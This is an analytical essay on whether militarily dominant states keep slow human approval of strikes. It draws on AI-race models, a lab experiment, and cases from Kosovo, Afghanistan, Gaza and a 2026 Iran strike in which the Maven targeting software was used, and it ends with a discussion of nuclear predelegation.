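In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks, and they find that the stronger side can be the more careful one. The risks, such as accidental escalation or uncontrolled spread of the technology, fall on everyone. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard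 catches up.

A calculation with made-up numbers, much simpler than the model, shows why hostility and capability both matter. If deploying an untested weapon brings a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which the laggard would lose 100, the expected loss is 10.

- A very hostile laggard that is close to the leader values the advantage at 40 and has a 50 percent chance of getting it. The expected gain is 20, so it deploys.
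- An equally hostile but weak laggard has only a 10 percent chance. The expected gain is 4, so it waits.
- A capable but less hostile laggard values the advantage at 15. The expected gain is 7.5, and it waits too.

A gap can therefore be more dangerous than a tie. The very hostile laggard gambles because it is behind, and it presumably has less need to once it catches up. This counts against the view that dominance makes the use of force more careful, because the leader may keep all its vetoes while its strength leads the rival to remove its own. The leader's response probably depends on how much of its lead would survive a successful gamble by the rival. If it would keep most of its lead, it has little reason to change its rules, but if it would fall behind, it has the same reasons as the laggard to cut corners.

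The paper also finds that when states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may help less than expected, or even backfire, because states respond by taking more risk. Suppose engineers in the example cut the chance of disaster from 10 to 6 percent. The less hostile laggard now expects to lose 6 and gain 7.5, so it deploys, and the risk rises from zero to 6 percent. Approval rules could have the same effect. A government that trusts its lawyers and commanders to catch bad strikes may send armed drones to places where it otherwise would not.

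Risk also depends on how the rivals see each other. In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cite earlier findings that a state which overestimates its rival may overinvest in capability, raising the risk, while one that learns it is far behind may give up the prize, lowering the risk. In their own model, states compete less when they discover they are far apart but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close.

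One of their illustrations is the race for the first nuclear bomb. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. In late 1944 the Alsos mission, a US intelligence team that followed the Allied armies through Europe, found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The project did not slow down, and Japan soon became the target. Joseph Rotblat seems to have been the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. With such a large lead, the US could have been more careful, but its government wanted the weapon for reasons that did not depend on Germany.

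### What people do when they are ahead

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned the player more right away. From the sixth round on, each round had a one in five chance of being the last. The company that had gone further won a prize, but it could then lose everything. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

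Before running the study, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Players facing a maximum risk of 60 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 90 percent.

The result about leaders comes from analyses that were not planned in advance. If both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This evidence is weak, because the effect is barely statistically significant at the usual threshold when the analysis controls for each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). The rival's last move mattered more. For players who were level and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 80 percent.

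Not every leader became more careful, either. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those with bigger leads were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again, and the eventual winners chose Unsafe more often on average than the losers. How a side got ahead may therefore matter, since someone who wins by cutting corners has some reason to think it works.

Online players risking small payments are a poor substitute for a general staff, and the risk in this game fell only on the player who took it. Still, the data fit the idea that a lead reduces the pressure to take risks, at least for players who were not already taking them.

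### A hegemon that uses more people

*Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024), from the Dutch research institute TNO, comes closer to the question of human control. It extends an older simulation of the US and Soviet nuclear build-up to model 30 years of rivalry between a hegemon and a rising state. The hegemon starts with the larger economy and with more and better autonomous weapons, but the rising state's economy grows faster. Each state misjudges the other's autonomous weapons by around 25 percent and builds more when it feels insecure.

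They ran 5,000 simulations with different combinations of budgets, delays, training times and other uncertain inputs. They count it as an arms race when a state's defence spending rises by more than half within five years. The winner is the state with the higher total effectiveness after 30 years, calculated as its number of autonomous weapons multiplied by their average effectiveness.

About 40 percent of the runs ended in an arms race, which does not match the claim in the paper's abstract that most did. Both states raised their spending in nearly four-fifths of the races. The hegemon won only 26 percent of the races and lost its lead in the rest. Without a race, it won half the time.

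Wilmes and van Waas then tried two policies. In one, both states agree to cap the autonomy of their weapons at level five on a scale devised by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, where a machine suggests an action and carries it out only if a human approves. In the other, the hegemon obstructs the rising state's programme, for example by blocking exports of computer chips or luring away its scientists.

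| Policy | Runs with an arms race | Races the hegemon wins | Hegemon wins when there is no race | Hegemon wins, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% | 40% |
| Both states cap autonomy | 29% | 12% | 49% | 38% |
| Hegemon obstructs its rival | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |

The last column, which does not appear in their paper, combines the others. They stress that the hegemon wins far fewer races under the cap because it can no longer use its better technology. But there are also fewer races, so its overall chance of winning falls only from about 40 to 38 percent. If the simulation were right, a hegemon could agree to human approval on both sides with almost no disadvantage, although any race that did start would be much more dangerous for it.

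That assumes the rising state keeps the agreement. Wilmes and van Waas doubt that anyone could easily check whether it does, since autonomy is harder to count than missiles and civilian products can quickly become weapons. They also argue that a cap may worsen arms races by leaving the two sides to compete only in numbers. The cap made races less frequent in their model runs, so they must mean that the remaining races would be more intense.

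Obstruction looks far better for the hegemon, but partly because the model leaves out the disadvantages of obstruction. In the simulation, chip bans and recruitment schemes never fail or disrupt trade, and no third country objects. When the rising state obstructs the hegemon in return, there are no arms races and the hegemon wins 97 percent of runs, which seems implausibly good for mutual sabotage.

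### Does human control make the hegemon lose?

Wilmes and van Waas's most relevant conclusion for approval chains is that a hegemon requiring more human control "risks losing". They assume that the hegemon insists on more human control than its rival. In the runs that the rising state wins, the hegemon needs more people than its rival to operate its autonomous weapons. The few runs the hegemon loses under mutual obstruction also have high numbers of operators. They add that it may be advisable for the hegemon to reconsider its ethical standards if they seriously hold it back.

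"Human control" here means more operators per weapon and longer training for them, both of which cost money. Suppose a drone costs 10 units and each operator adds 5 in pay and training. A hegemon that uses three operators per drone pays 25 for each drone, while a rising state that uses one pays 15. With a budget of 600 against 300, the hegemon has 24 drones to its rival's 20. The fleets become equal when the rival's budget reaches 60 percent of the hegemon's. If the rival's budget grows 3 percent a year relative to the hegemon's, that takes about 6 years, compared with 23 years if both sides used the same number of operators per drone.

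So the finding is plausible within its limits. Three operators for one drone is also a reasonable assumption, given the size of drone crews in Ukraine. But staff are the part of human control that a rich state can most easily buy. It is harder to make up for the extra minutes that approval takes, and the simulation leaves these out because it contains no fighting. It therefore doesn't include cases where a launcher drives away while a drone crew waits for permission, or where a ship has to hold its fire.

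The simulation also leaves out mistaken strikes, so operators never stop a drone from attacking a friendly vehicle, wasting a missile on a decoy or starting a war by accident. If three operators made each drone two-thirds more effective than one did, the hegemon would get as much for its money as its rival. Leaving out these errors makes human control look too expensive, but leaving out delay has the opposite effect, and it is unclear which omission matters more.

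Wilmes and van Waas report which inputs went together with defeat, but not how much the hegemon's chances fall when only the number of operators changes. The number of operators was not the only such input. The hegemon won races only when it could buy autonomous weapons faster than its rival, for instance, and the rising state always had the faster-growing economy. The score also counts only autonomous weapons, so a country could lose on this measure and still have many more crewed aircraft, ships and nuclear weapons.

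*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a preprint about failures of cooperation, describes autonomous drones as needing fewer operators and responding faster than remotely piloted ones, but making more errors without human oversight. A useful model would give staffing, speed and errors each a value and then model a fight between the two sides. No formal model from 2025 or 2026 seems to do this. Only the combat equations include the delay from human approval, and they leave out the politics that the race models cover.

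### Where the models disagree

The models differ most on two closely matched rivals. In the Armstrong model, a tie is the worst case, because neither side takes any precautions and disaster is certain. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two very hostile states may be safer once the laggard has caught up. The difference may arise because the slightest lead wins the whole prize in the Armstrong model. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter this much. They also find that a race is safer when states can see each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except when small leads matter a great deal. That exception might explain why openness looks so harmful in the Armstrong results.

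Two states that can both retaliate with nuclear weapons are probably closer to the gentler case, since a small edge in drones would not let either conquer the other. If one of them thought a new weapon could destroy the other's submarines, the Armstrong model might describe them better. Close rivals should therefore find it easier to keep human approval when neither expects to win everything by being a little faster.

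The race models are more reassuring when the laggard is far behind, because the leader has a large budget and the laggard has little to gain from gambling. But capabilities never change in the Armstrong model, whereas in the TNO simulation a weaker state that sees a large gap invests to close it. Wilmes and van Waas find that a large imbalance makes races more likely and more intense. Races generally did not occur when the two states were slow to react to each other and the rising state could not build high-quality systems and needed many people to run the ones it had. That description might fit a militia or a poor country, but it does not fit a state with a growing economy and a chip industry. The hegemon might therefore have a lot of room for careful approval now and much less in ten years.

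A leader that wants to stay careful for a long time therefore has to think about how to keep its lead, and obstructing its rival is only one way. *The IAEA Solution*, a model that Stafford and Trager also worked on, describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This bargain can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer. But when being ahead is very valuable, it prevents a race only for gaps of certain sizes, so a rival may prefer to compete even if the leader is willing to share.

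## Have dominant states accepted slower approval in war?

The race models do not settle whether a government far ahead of its enemy would use its slack for careful approval. Very unequal wars offer more direct evidence. In some, the stronger side spent years letting lawyers, allied governments or a president delay its strikes. In others, it removed people from the approval chain or rushed them, even though its enemy had grown no stronger.

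### Kosovo, 1999

On 24 March 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. NATO's nineteen members spent hundreds of times as much on defence as Yugoslavia, so the alliance had plenty of military slack. Its approval chain was unusually long because NATO decides by consensus, so any member could block a new phase of the campaign.

General Wesley Clark, the American who commanded NATO's forces, reviewed individual targets, as did military lawyers and the Pentagon. According to Dana Priest's reporting in the Washington Post that September, the American, British and French leaders also reviewed the most sensitive targets themselves, such as those in central Belgrade. France opposed bombing the bridges in the city centre, and NATO left them standing. But the United States ran its stealth bombers through a separate national channel,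 so its allies had less say over those missions.

Approval for some targets took days or weeks. Many officials had expected Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, to give in within days, but he held out for 78 days. General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, told a Senate committee afterwards that he would have struck the leadership and Belgrade's power supply on the first night. It is hard to say how much the vetoes delayed the campaign, since bad weather and a shortage of aircraft also slowed the early weeks.

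NATO lost two aircraft and nobody in combat. Yugoslav forces drove about 850,000 people out of Kosovo, and Human Rights Watch later counted about 500 civilians killed by NATO's bombs. NATO could accept slow approval in the sense that it won with losses it would tolerate, but if the vetoes prolonged the war, the people of Kosovo suffered most from the delay.

Allied leaders loosened the rules in late April, when they met in Washington and agreed to attack a wider range of targets. The list grew from about 170 fixed targets before the war to more than 900 by the end. Yugoslavia was no stronger than in March, but a month of bombing had failed and governments feared for NATO's credibility. They approved more categories of targets in advance but kept their vetoes over sensitive targets.

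The vetoes did not prevent the campaign's most notorious mistake, the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May, which killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target, believing the building belonged to a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, its director, told Congress that the databases reviewers relied on still listed the embassy at its old address. The extra reviewers repeated the mistake because they used the same records. One intelligence officer doubted the location and telephoned to warn others, but the strike went ahead.

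### Afghanistan, from 2009

By 2009 the United States and its allies had fought the Taliban for almost eight years, and civilian deaths from air strikes had turned many Afghans against the coalition. That July its commander, General Stanley McChrystal, issued a tactical directive that allowed air strikes and artillery fire on homes only under narrow conditions, chiefly to protect troops who could not otherwise escape. Soldiers who could safely withdraw were supposed to do so, even if the enemy got away.

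A patrol that wanted an air strike had to convince a controller trained to direct aircraft, its own commander and often a headquarters with a lawyer that the conditions were met. The coalition did not publish average waiting times. In the worst known case, insurgents ambushed Afghan troops and their American advisers in the village of Ganjgal on 8 September 2009. Officers at a nearby base refused most of their requests for artillery, and helicopters took more than an hour to arrive. Four Americans died and a fifth died later of his wounds. Survivors blamed the directive, while the military's investigation mostly blamed poor leadership in the command post. Both may be right, since nervous officers can apply a rule more strictly than its text requires.

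The United Nations mission in Afghanistan attributed 552 civilian deaths to air strikes in 2008, 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010. Over the same period, annual deaths among foreign troops more than doubled, to about 700. But the coalition had also more than doubled in size, and roadside bombs, which air strikes rarely prevent, caused a large share of the deaths, so these figures do not show that the directive caused the additional deaths.

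Restraint may also have saved some soldiers. In a 2010 working paper, Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro compared Afghan districts before and after civilians came to harm. They estimated that an average incident caused by the coalition, with two civilian casualties, led to about six more violent incidents over the next six weeks in a district of typical size. If that is right, fewer later attacks offset some of the danger that slow approval adds for soldiers. But that benefit is spread over a whole district and several weeks, while a patrol waiting for an airstrike is in danger immediately.

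General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal, reissued the directive in August 2010 and barred lower commanders from adding their own restrictions without his approval. Evidently each level of command had been adding restrictions to those set by the level above. In June 2012, after a strike killed 18 civilians at a house in Logar province, General John Allen tightened the rules again.

The larger loosening came in 2017, when Defense Secretary James Mattis told Congress that he had dropped the requirement that Taliban fighters be close to friendly forces before aircraft could attack them. Between 2016 and 2019, the number of weapons US aircraft released in Afghanistan each year rose from about 1,300 to 7,400, and the UN's count of civilians killed in air strikes, which includes strikes by the Afghan air force, rose from 250 to 700. Few American soldiers were dying by then, but the insurgents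 were gaining ground, and commanders argued that the old rules helped the Taliban.

### When the White House approves the target

Outside recognised battlefields, the United States gave several officials the power to hold up a strike. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), which President Obama signed, covered strikes on suspected terrorists in places such as Yemen and Somalia. When an agency wanted to kill a particular person, its own lawyers and those of the National Security Council had to review the file, and intelligence analysts added an assessment. Deputies from eight departments and agencies then discussed the case. The head of the agency could approve the killing only if the heads of the relevant departments agreed unanimously and the president had been told. If any of them objected, the case went to the president, who could overrule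 the objection.

Most of this delay came before anyone had the target in sight. Once a name was approved, the agency could strike under a plan for that country, provided it had "near certainty" that the right person was present and that no non-combatants would be hurt. Drone operators might have to watch a house until the family left. If a brief chance to strike did not fit the plan, the decision went to the president. When the document was released in 2016, a White House spokesman told PBS that its protections for civilians went beyond what the law requires.

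There is no public count of targets who escaped while officials deliberated, but the administration exempted places where it wanted to strike often. In August 2016 it classed the Libyan city of Sirte, then held by the Islamic State group, as an area of active hostilities. US aircraft carried out nearly 500 strikes there in under five months without following the 2013 procedures. The United States therefore accepted slow approval for a few killings a month but dropped it when it wanted to strike several times a day.

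Presidents have since changed the rules three times:

- President Trump replaced them in 2017. Under the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), agencies proposed "operating principles" for a campaign, including the level of officer who could approve strikes. Once these had approval, individual names no longer needed to go through Washington. The text kept near certainty that no non-combatants would die, but allowed variations.
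- President Biden's White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, from October 2022, brought back presidential approval of each named person. Other targets needed a special exception, which the president could grant case by case or in advance for a whole country.
- Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and reinstated his own rules, which were still in force according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026).

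Officials said they loosened the rules in 2025 to save time. A defence official told Air Force Times (*Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*, 2025) that military leaders blamed White House involvement for slow responses to time-sensitive targets. Lake (2025), in a Free Press interview with Trump's counterterrorism director, Sebastian Gorka, wrote that under the old protocols the president or the national security adviser had to sign off on every strike. But under Biden's memorandum, approval of a named person lasted until the next annual review, and agencies could use force against that person in the meantime, although redacted passages may add further steps.

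The American Civil Liberties Union's *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill* argues that both Obama's and Trump's rules allowed killing in countries where Congress had not authorised force. On this view, the officials in the approval chain were careful about whom to kill, but nobody outside the executive could stop them.

Al-Qaeda and its affiliates were far weaker than the United States throughout these changes. US dominance made strict rules possible under Obama and Biden, but it did not keep them in place under Trump, since a president can revoke such rules with a signature.

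### Gaza after 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and allied groups from Gaza killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israel had tanks, an air force and total control of the sky, and Hamas had none of these. According to a New York Times investigation published in December 2024, the Israeli command issued an order that afternoon giving mid-ranking officers authority to strike thousands of fighters and sites that had rarely been targeted before. Officers could risk killing up to 20 civilians per strike. The newspaper reported that in earlier wars with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, and had sometimes accepted up to five.

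The Israeli army fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks. It tightened some of the rules in November, but they remained much looser than before the war. By the end of 2025 the Gaza health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters, had counted more than 70,000 dead. The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its forces had followed the law in an unprecedented situation, against an enemy that hid among civilians.

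How long officers spent on each target is still disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing interviews with six intelligence officers, reported that software called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to verify each target independently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) conclude from later reporting that the account of officers deciding within seconds was "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

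If commanders chose the thresholds, the approval chain worked as they wanted, and a very strong army decided within hours to accept many more civilian deaths, although its advantage over Hamas was much the same on 8 October as on 6 October. That would make Gaza stronger evidence against the idea that dominance brings care. If officers had instead lost control of a fast machine, better software or more staff might have solved the problem.

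### Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Stanley (2026), *Written Statement for the Record*, gives the Pentagon's account of the targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also says that coordinating targets in the region now takes hours instead of weeks. He may mean different steps, but he does not specify which step takes seconds.

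On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles struck a school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown new walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

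The site went through the usual approval chain, but Maven had cut several hours' work on target lists to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

The Pentagon teams that map where civilians live and suggest safer ways to strike did not look at the Minab site. They had routinely checked targets in recent years, though no rule required it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. The officials were not sure that such a check would have caught the mistake.

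The check would have taken little labor. If each target took one person an hour, 1,000 targets would take one person 125 working days, or about six months, and a team of ten two and a half weeks. The United States chose the date of the attack and could easily have paid ten people, or a hundred, to do the checks beforehand.

A War on the Rocks article on AI in targeting calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure assumes one person made every decision in turn on the day itself, but many people had worked on the first day's list before the war began. The school was also a fixed building, so a week's delay would have done little military harm. Officials cited by the Los Angeles Times blamed the time pressure on the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack.

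Planners wanted that blow because they hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but Iran did respond. According to an Army investigation described in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, the opening attacks on US bases were the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. A drone killed six Army reservists in Kuwait on 1 March. Hitting missile launchers quickly may well have saved American lives, which justifies haste over the launchers but not over every building on the target list.

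The Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reports that Hegseth said the United States never targets civilians when the Pentagon announced the investigation. United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a White House spokeswoman replied that Iran was the only party that had committed war crimes. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers intend to hold back the report until after the congressional elections, though the final date is undecided.

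On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to control decisions that AI has helped to make (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). At Minab, people apparently approved the target without learning what it was, which supports the warning. It is less clear whether AI caused the mistake, because outdated records and similar trust in a shared database led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in 1999, when the targeting chain was much slower.

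Training may reduce excessive trust in software. Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identify targets, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets relied on the algorithm more sensibly than 702 comparable members of the public in nine countries. But a twelve-minute survey for course credit puts far less pressure on people than preparing the first day of a war.

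### What came before the rules loosened

In none of these cases did the stronger side loosen its rules because its enemy had caught up with it.

| Case | What had changed | Effect on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, April 1999 | A month of bombing had failed | Allies approved more kinds of target |
| Afghanistan, July 2009 | Civilian deaths had alienated Afghans | Tighter limits on bombing homes |
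| Afghanistan, 2017 | The Taliban were gaining ground | Aircraft could attack fighters far from friendly troops |
| Gaza, October 2023 | Hamas had killed about 1,200 people | Mid-ranking officers could approve many more strikes |
| US counterterrorism, January 2025 | A new president had taken office | White House approval ended for most strikes |
| Iran, February 2026 | The government wanted a large first blow and expected retaliation | Fewer reviewers and less time |

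Perceived threat explains Gaza very well, since the rules changed on the day of the attack. Fear of casualties seems to matter too, although the United States loosened its rules in Afghanistan in 2017, when American losses were low. Neither explains the US changes of 2025, which followed a change of government and of beliefs about rules. Hegseth later promised troops "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement", a line that Just Security quotes critically. He also told senators that the United States must "stay ahead" in military AI (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*), so some of the pressure may come from rivals it is not currently fighting.

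This comparison is biased against the power ratio, which hardly changes during a war and so cannot explain a change of rules in the middle of one. The ratio might still affect how strict the initial rules are. The United States used its strictest procedures against small groups that could not seriously hurt it, and looser ones at Sirte and in Iran. But it also struck much more often at Sirte and in Iran, so the difference may be due to the number of targets. Israel had an enormous advantage over Hamas, yet its rules were among the loosest.

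Larger studies measure something related, the deliberate killing of civilians. In *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco analysed all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. They expected armies to kill civilians when leaders thought it would force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, wars against guerrillas, long wars and wars in which they had expansive aims. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed no fewer than others. Neither democracy nor ethnic and religious differences between the enemies explained who killed more.

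Alexander Downes reached a similar result in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), using about 100 interstate wars from 1816 to 2003. He argues that governments target civilians when they are desperate to avoid defeat or to win without losing many more soldiers. Costly wars of attrition and plans to annex land were the strongest predictors of such targeting. Democracies were no more restrained than dictatorships and, in wars of attrition, were somewhat more likely to target civilians, perhaps because voters punish leaders for casualties.

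*Draining the Sea*, a 2004 study by Valentino, Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay, links threat to mass killing even more directly. They found that, across 147 wars between 1945 and 2000, mass killing was much more likely in guerrilla wars, especially where the guerrillas seriously threatened the government and had wide civilian support. Governments are usually far better armed than guerrillas, so in these wars their strength did little to prevent mass killing.

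None of this proves anything about approval chains, because an army can delegate authority and still try to spare civilians, or kill thousands of them on the written orders of its highest officers. The researchers also had to judge from incomplete records whether killings were deliberate. The studies do suggest that dominance encourages restraint mainly when it brings a quick and easy victory. If the stronger side gets stuck in a long war, it again has the usual reasons to remove restraints.

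### Other uses for a lead

A government with military slack may prefer to use it to protect its own soldiers. In Kosovo, President Clinton announced at the start that he did not intend to send ground troops to fight, and NATO aircraft mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of many Yugoslav weapons. On 14 April, pilots mistook a refugee convoy near Djakovica for a military one and killed about 70 people. NATO then let some aircraft fly lower to identify targets, so its pilots took more risk to protect civilians. Some lawyers would require stronger sides in general to accept such risk. In Libya in 2011, the Obama administration argued that the bombing did not count as "hostilities" under the law limiting presidential wars, partly because the risk to American troops was small.

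Israeli scholars have openly debated this use of slack. In 2005 the philosopher Asa Kasher and Major General Amos Yadlin wrote that, outside territory a state controls, its duty to its own soldiers comes before its duty to enemy civilians near terrorists. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers should accept the same risks they would if the civilians were their compatriots. Those risks often include waiting for slow approval.

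In *Bear Any Burden?* (2010), Valentino, Huth and Croco found that highly democratic states lost significantly fewer soldiers and civilians in interstate wars from 1900 to 2005. They attributed this mostly to stronger armed forces and alliances, strategies that avoid casualties, and fighting far from home. These states used much of the slack their strength gave them to protect their own people.

These uses compete, as the combat arithmetic shows. The army of 300 loses 17 soldiers against the army of 100, or 35 if approval halves its fire. If the government sends only 200 and keeps 100 for another war, it loses 27 without an approval rule and 59 with one. A government may be able to bear the losses from either choice but not from both together.

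A dominant state can also use its military slack to win faster. By March 1945 Japan had lost most of its navy and could hardly defend its cities, so the United States could have bombed more selectively and still won. Instead, on the night of 9 March, American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed around 100,000 people. Commanders wanted to end the war sooner and avoid an invasion that might kill many American soldiers. Downes counts this as desperation, although the United States was in no danger of losing, because it expected to lose so many soldiers in winning.

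In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), the political scientist Andrew Mack gave a reason to expect the stronger side to care less about winning. He argued that a great power fighting a distant insurgency cannot be invaded by it, so the war is limited for the great power and total for the insurgents, who will therefore bear far greater losses. People in the great power ask why their soldiers are dying for something that doesn't threaten the country, and the government eventually gives up even though its army has not lost on the battlefield.

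Mack's argument has two opposite implications for approval rules. A state with little at stake can bear even defeat, so it can let a target go and keep lawyers and allies in the approval chain. But its public also has little patience for casualties or a long war, which gives commanders reasons to bomb from a safe height, act quickly and make fewer checks. Both pressures were present in Afghanistan, where the rules shifted back and forth between stricter and looser.

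Ivan Arreguín-Toft, an American political scientist, objected in 2001 that leaders of strong states often do think small wars are vital, as American presidents did in Vietnam. He preferred to explain the weaker side's victories by strategy. In his data on unequal wars from 1800 to 1998, the weaker side won 12 percent before 1850 but 55 percent after 1950, although the two sides' interests presumably hadn't become that much more unequal. His objection also applies to restraint, because a government that believes defeat would be a disaster will not feel it has slack, however large its budget.

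Israel's war in Gaza does not fit Mack's account, even though Israel was far stronger than Hamas. Gaza borders Israel, the attackers had just killed people in their homes, and Hamas still held hostages. How close the enemies are and what their governments fear losing therefore seem to predict how long an approval chain will survive better than the number of aircraft on each side does.

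## Do weaker nuclear powers loosen central control sooner?

For more than seventy years, governments with nuclear weapons have had to choose between careful approval and fast use, mostly in peacetime and with years to consider the choice. Most require the head of government to authorise a launch. This kind of central control differs from a distributed veto. The American president, for example, can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. Approval can still take too long, because officers have to reach one person, who may be asleep, cut off or dead.

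Leaders who worry that approval will be too slow can loosen control by predelegation, which means authorizing lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. They can also automate part of the process, so that a machine passes on the order or even gives it. If weaker states lack the slack for careful approval, we would expect them to take these steps sooner and more often than strong states.

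### Always and never

Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, called the basic problem of controlling nuclear weapons the always/never dilemma. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they order a launch, and never to go off by accident or without permission. Most precautions help with one aim at the expense of the other. Requiring a code from the capital stops a rogue colonel from firing a missile, but it also stops a loyal one from firing after the capital is destroyed. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilian leaders keep much tighter control over nuclear weapons than over other arms.

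Predelegation mostly helps ensure that nuclear weapons can always be used when needed. An officer with this authority must be able to give an order that looks genuine to everyone below him, so he could also give one the president didn't want. But Feaver and Geers describe predelegation as "essentially free", whereas communications that survive every possible attack would be prohibitively expensive, if anyone could build them at all. Poor states should therefore find predelegation especially tempting.

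In a 1992 article on emerging nuclear nations, Feaver argued that time pressure and civil-military relations decide how far leaders delegate. A government whose weapons or leaders could be destroyed within minutes has a reason to let commanders act alone, while a government that fears its own officers has a reason to keep the weapons out of their hands. If a government has both problems, neither choice is safe. Feaver had to deduce this from general principles because, according to *Rethinking Command and Control* (2015), reliable data on the newer nuclear states were scarce.

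Of the pressures to loosen central control, only time pressure depends much on relative power, and it also depends on geography. A weak state that distrusts its army may therefore keep very tight control. China did so for decades after its first nuclear test in 1964. The United States or the Soviet Union might have destroyed its small arsenal in a surprise attack, yet the Communist Party kept most warheads apart from their missiles and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In 2010 the political scientists Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros attributed this partly to Chinese leaders' belief that a few surviving weapons would be enough to deter an attack.

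In the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), the political scientist Vipin Narang argued that every nuclear state gives up sole possession of the ability to use its weapons at some point, whoever has the formal authority. A crew with an assembled missile and no lock can fire it even against orders. States differ in when they hand over that ability, which may be in peacetime, early in a crisis or only when war seems certain. Narang (2020) adds that some states "cannot afford to have their force fail impotent", so they may change their arrangements as a crisis gets worse.

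### Pakistan, India and the stronger neighbour

Narang's book *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014) offers a theory of which states plan for early use. It covers regional powers, meaning every nuclear state except the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, and it explains their postures, a term that includes weapons, plans for using them and command arrangements. The theory works through a series of conditions:

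- A state with a powerful ally that would probably step in can keep a small, ambiguous arsenal and use it to draw the ally into a crisis.
- A state without such an ally, but with a stronger neighbour that could invade, threatens to use nuclear weapons first against the invading army. Narang calls this asymmetric escalation.
- A state with neither usually plans to strike back only after a nuclear attack, which he calls assured retaliation. It may choose asymmetric escalation if its soldiers control the weapons and it can pay for a larger force.

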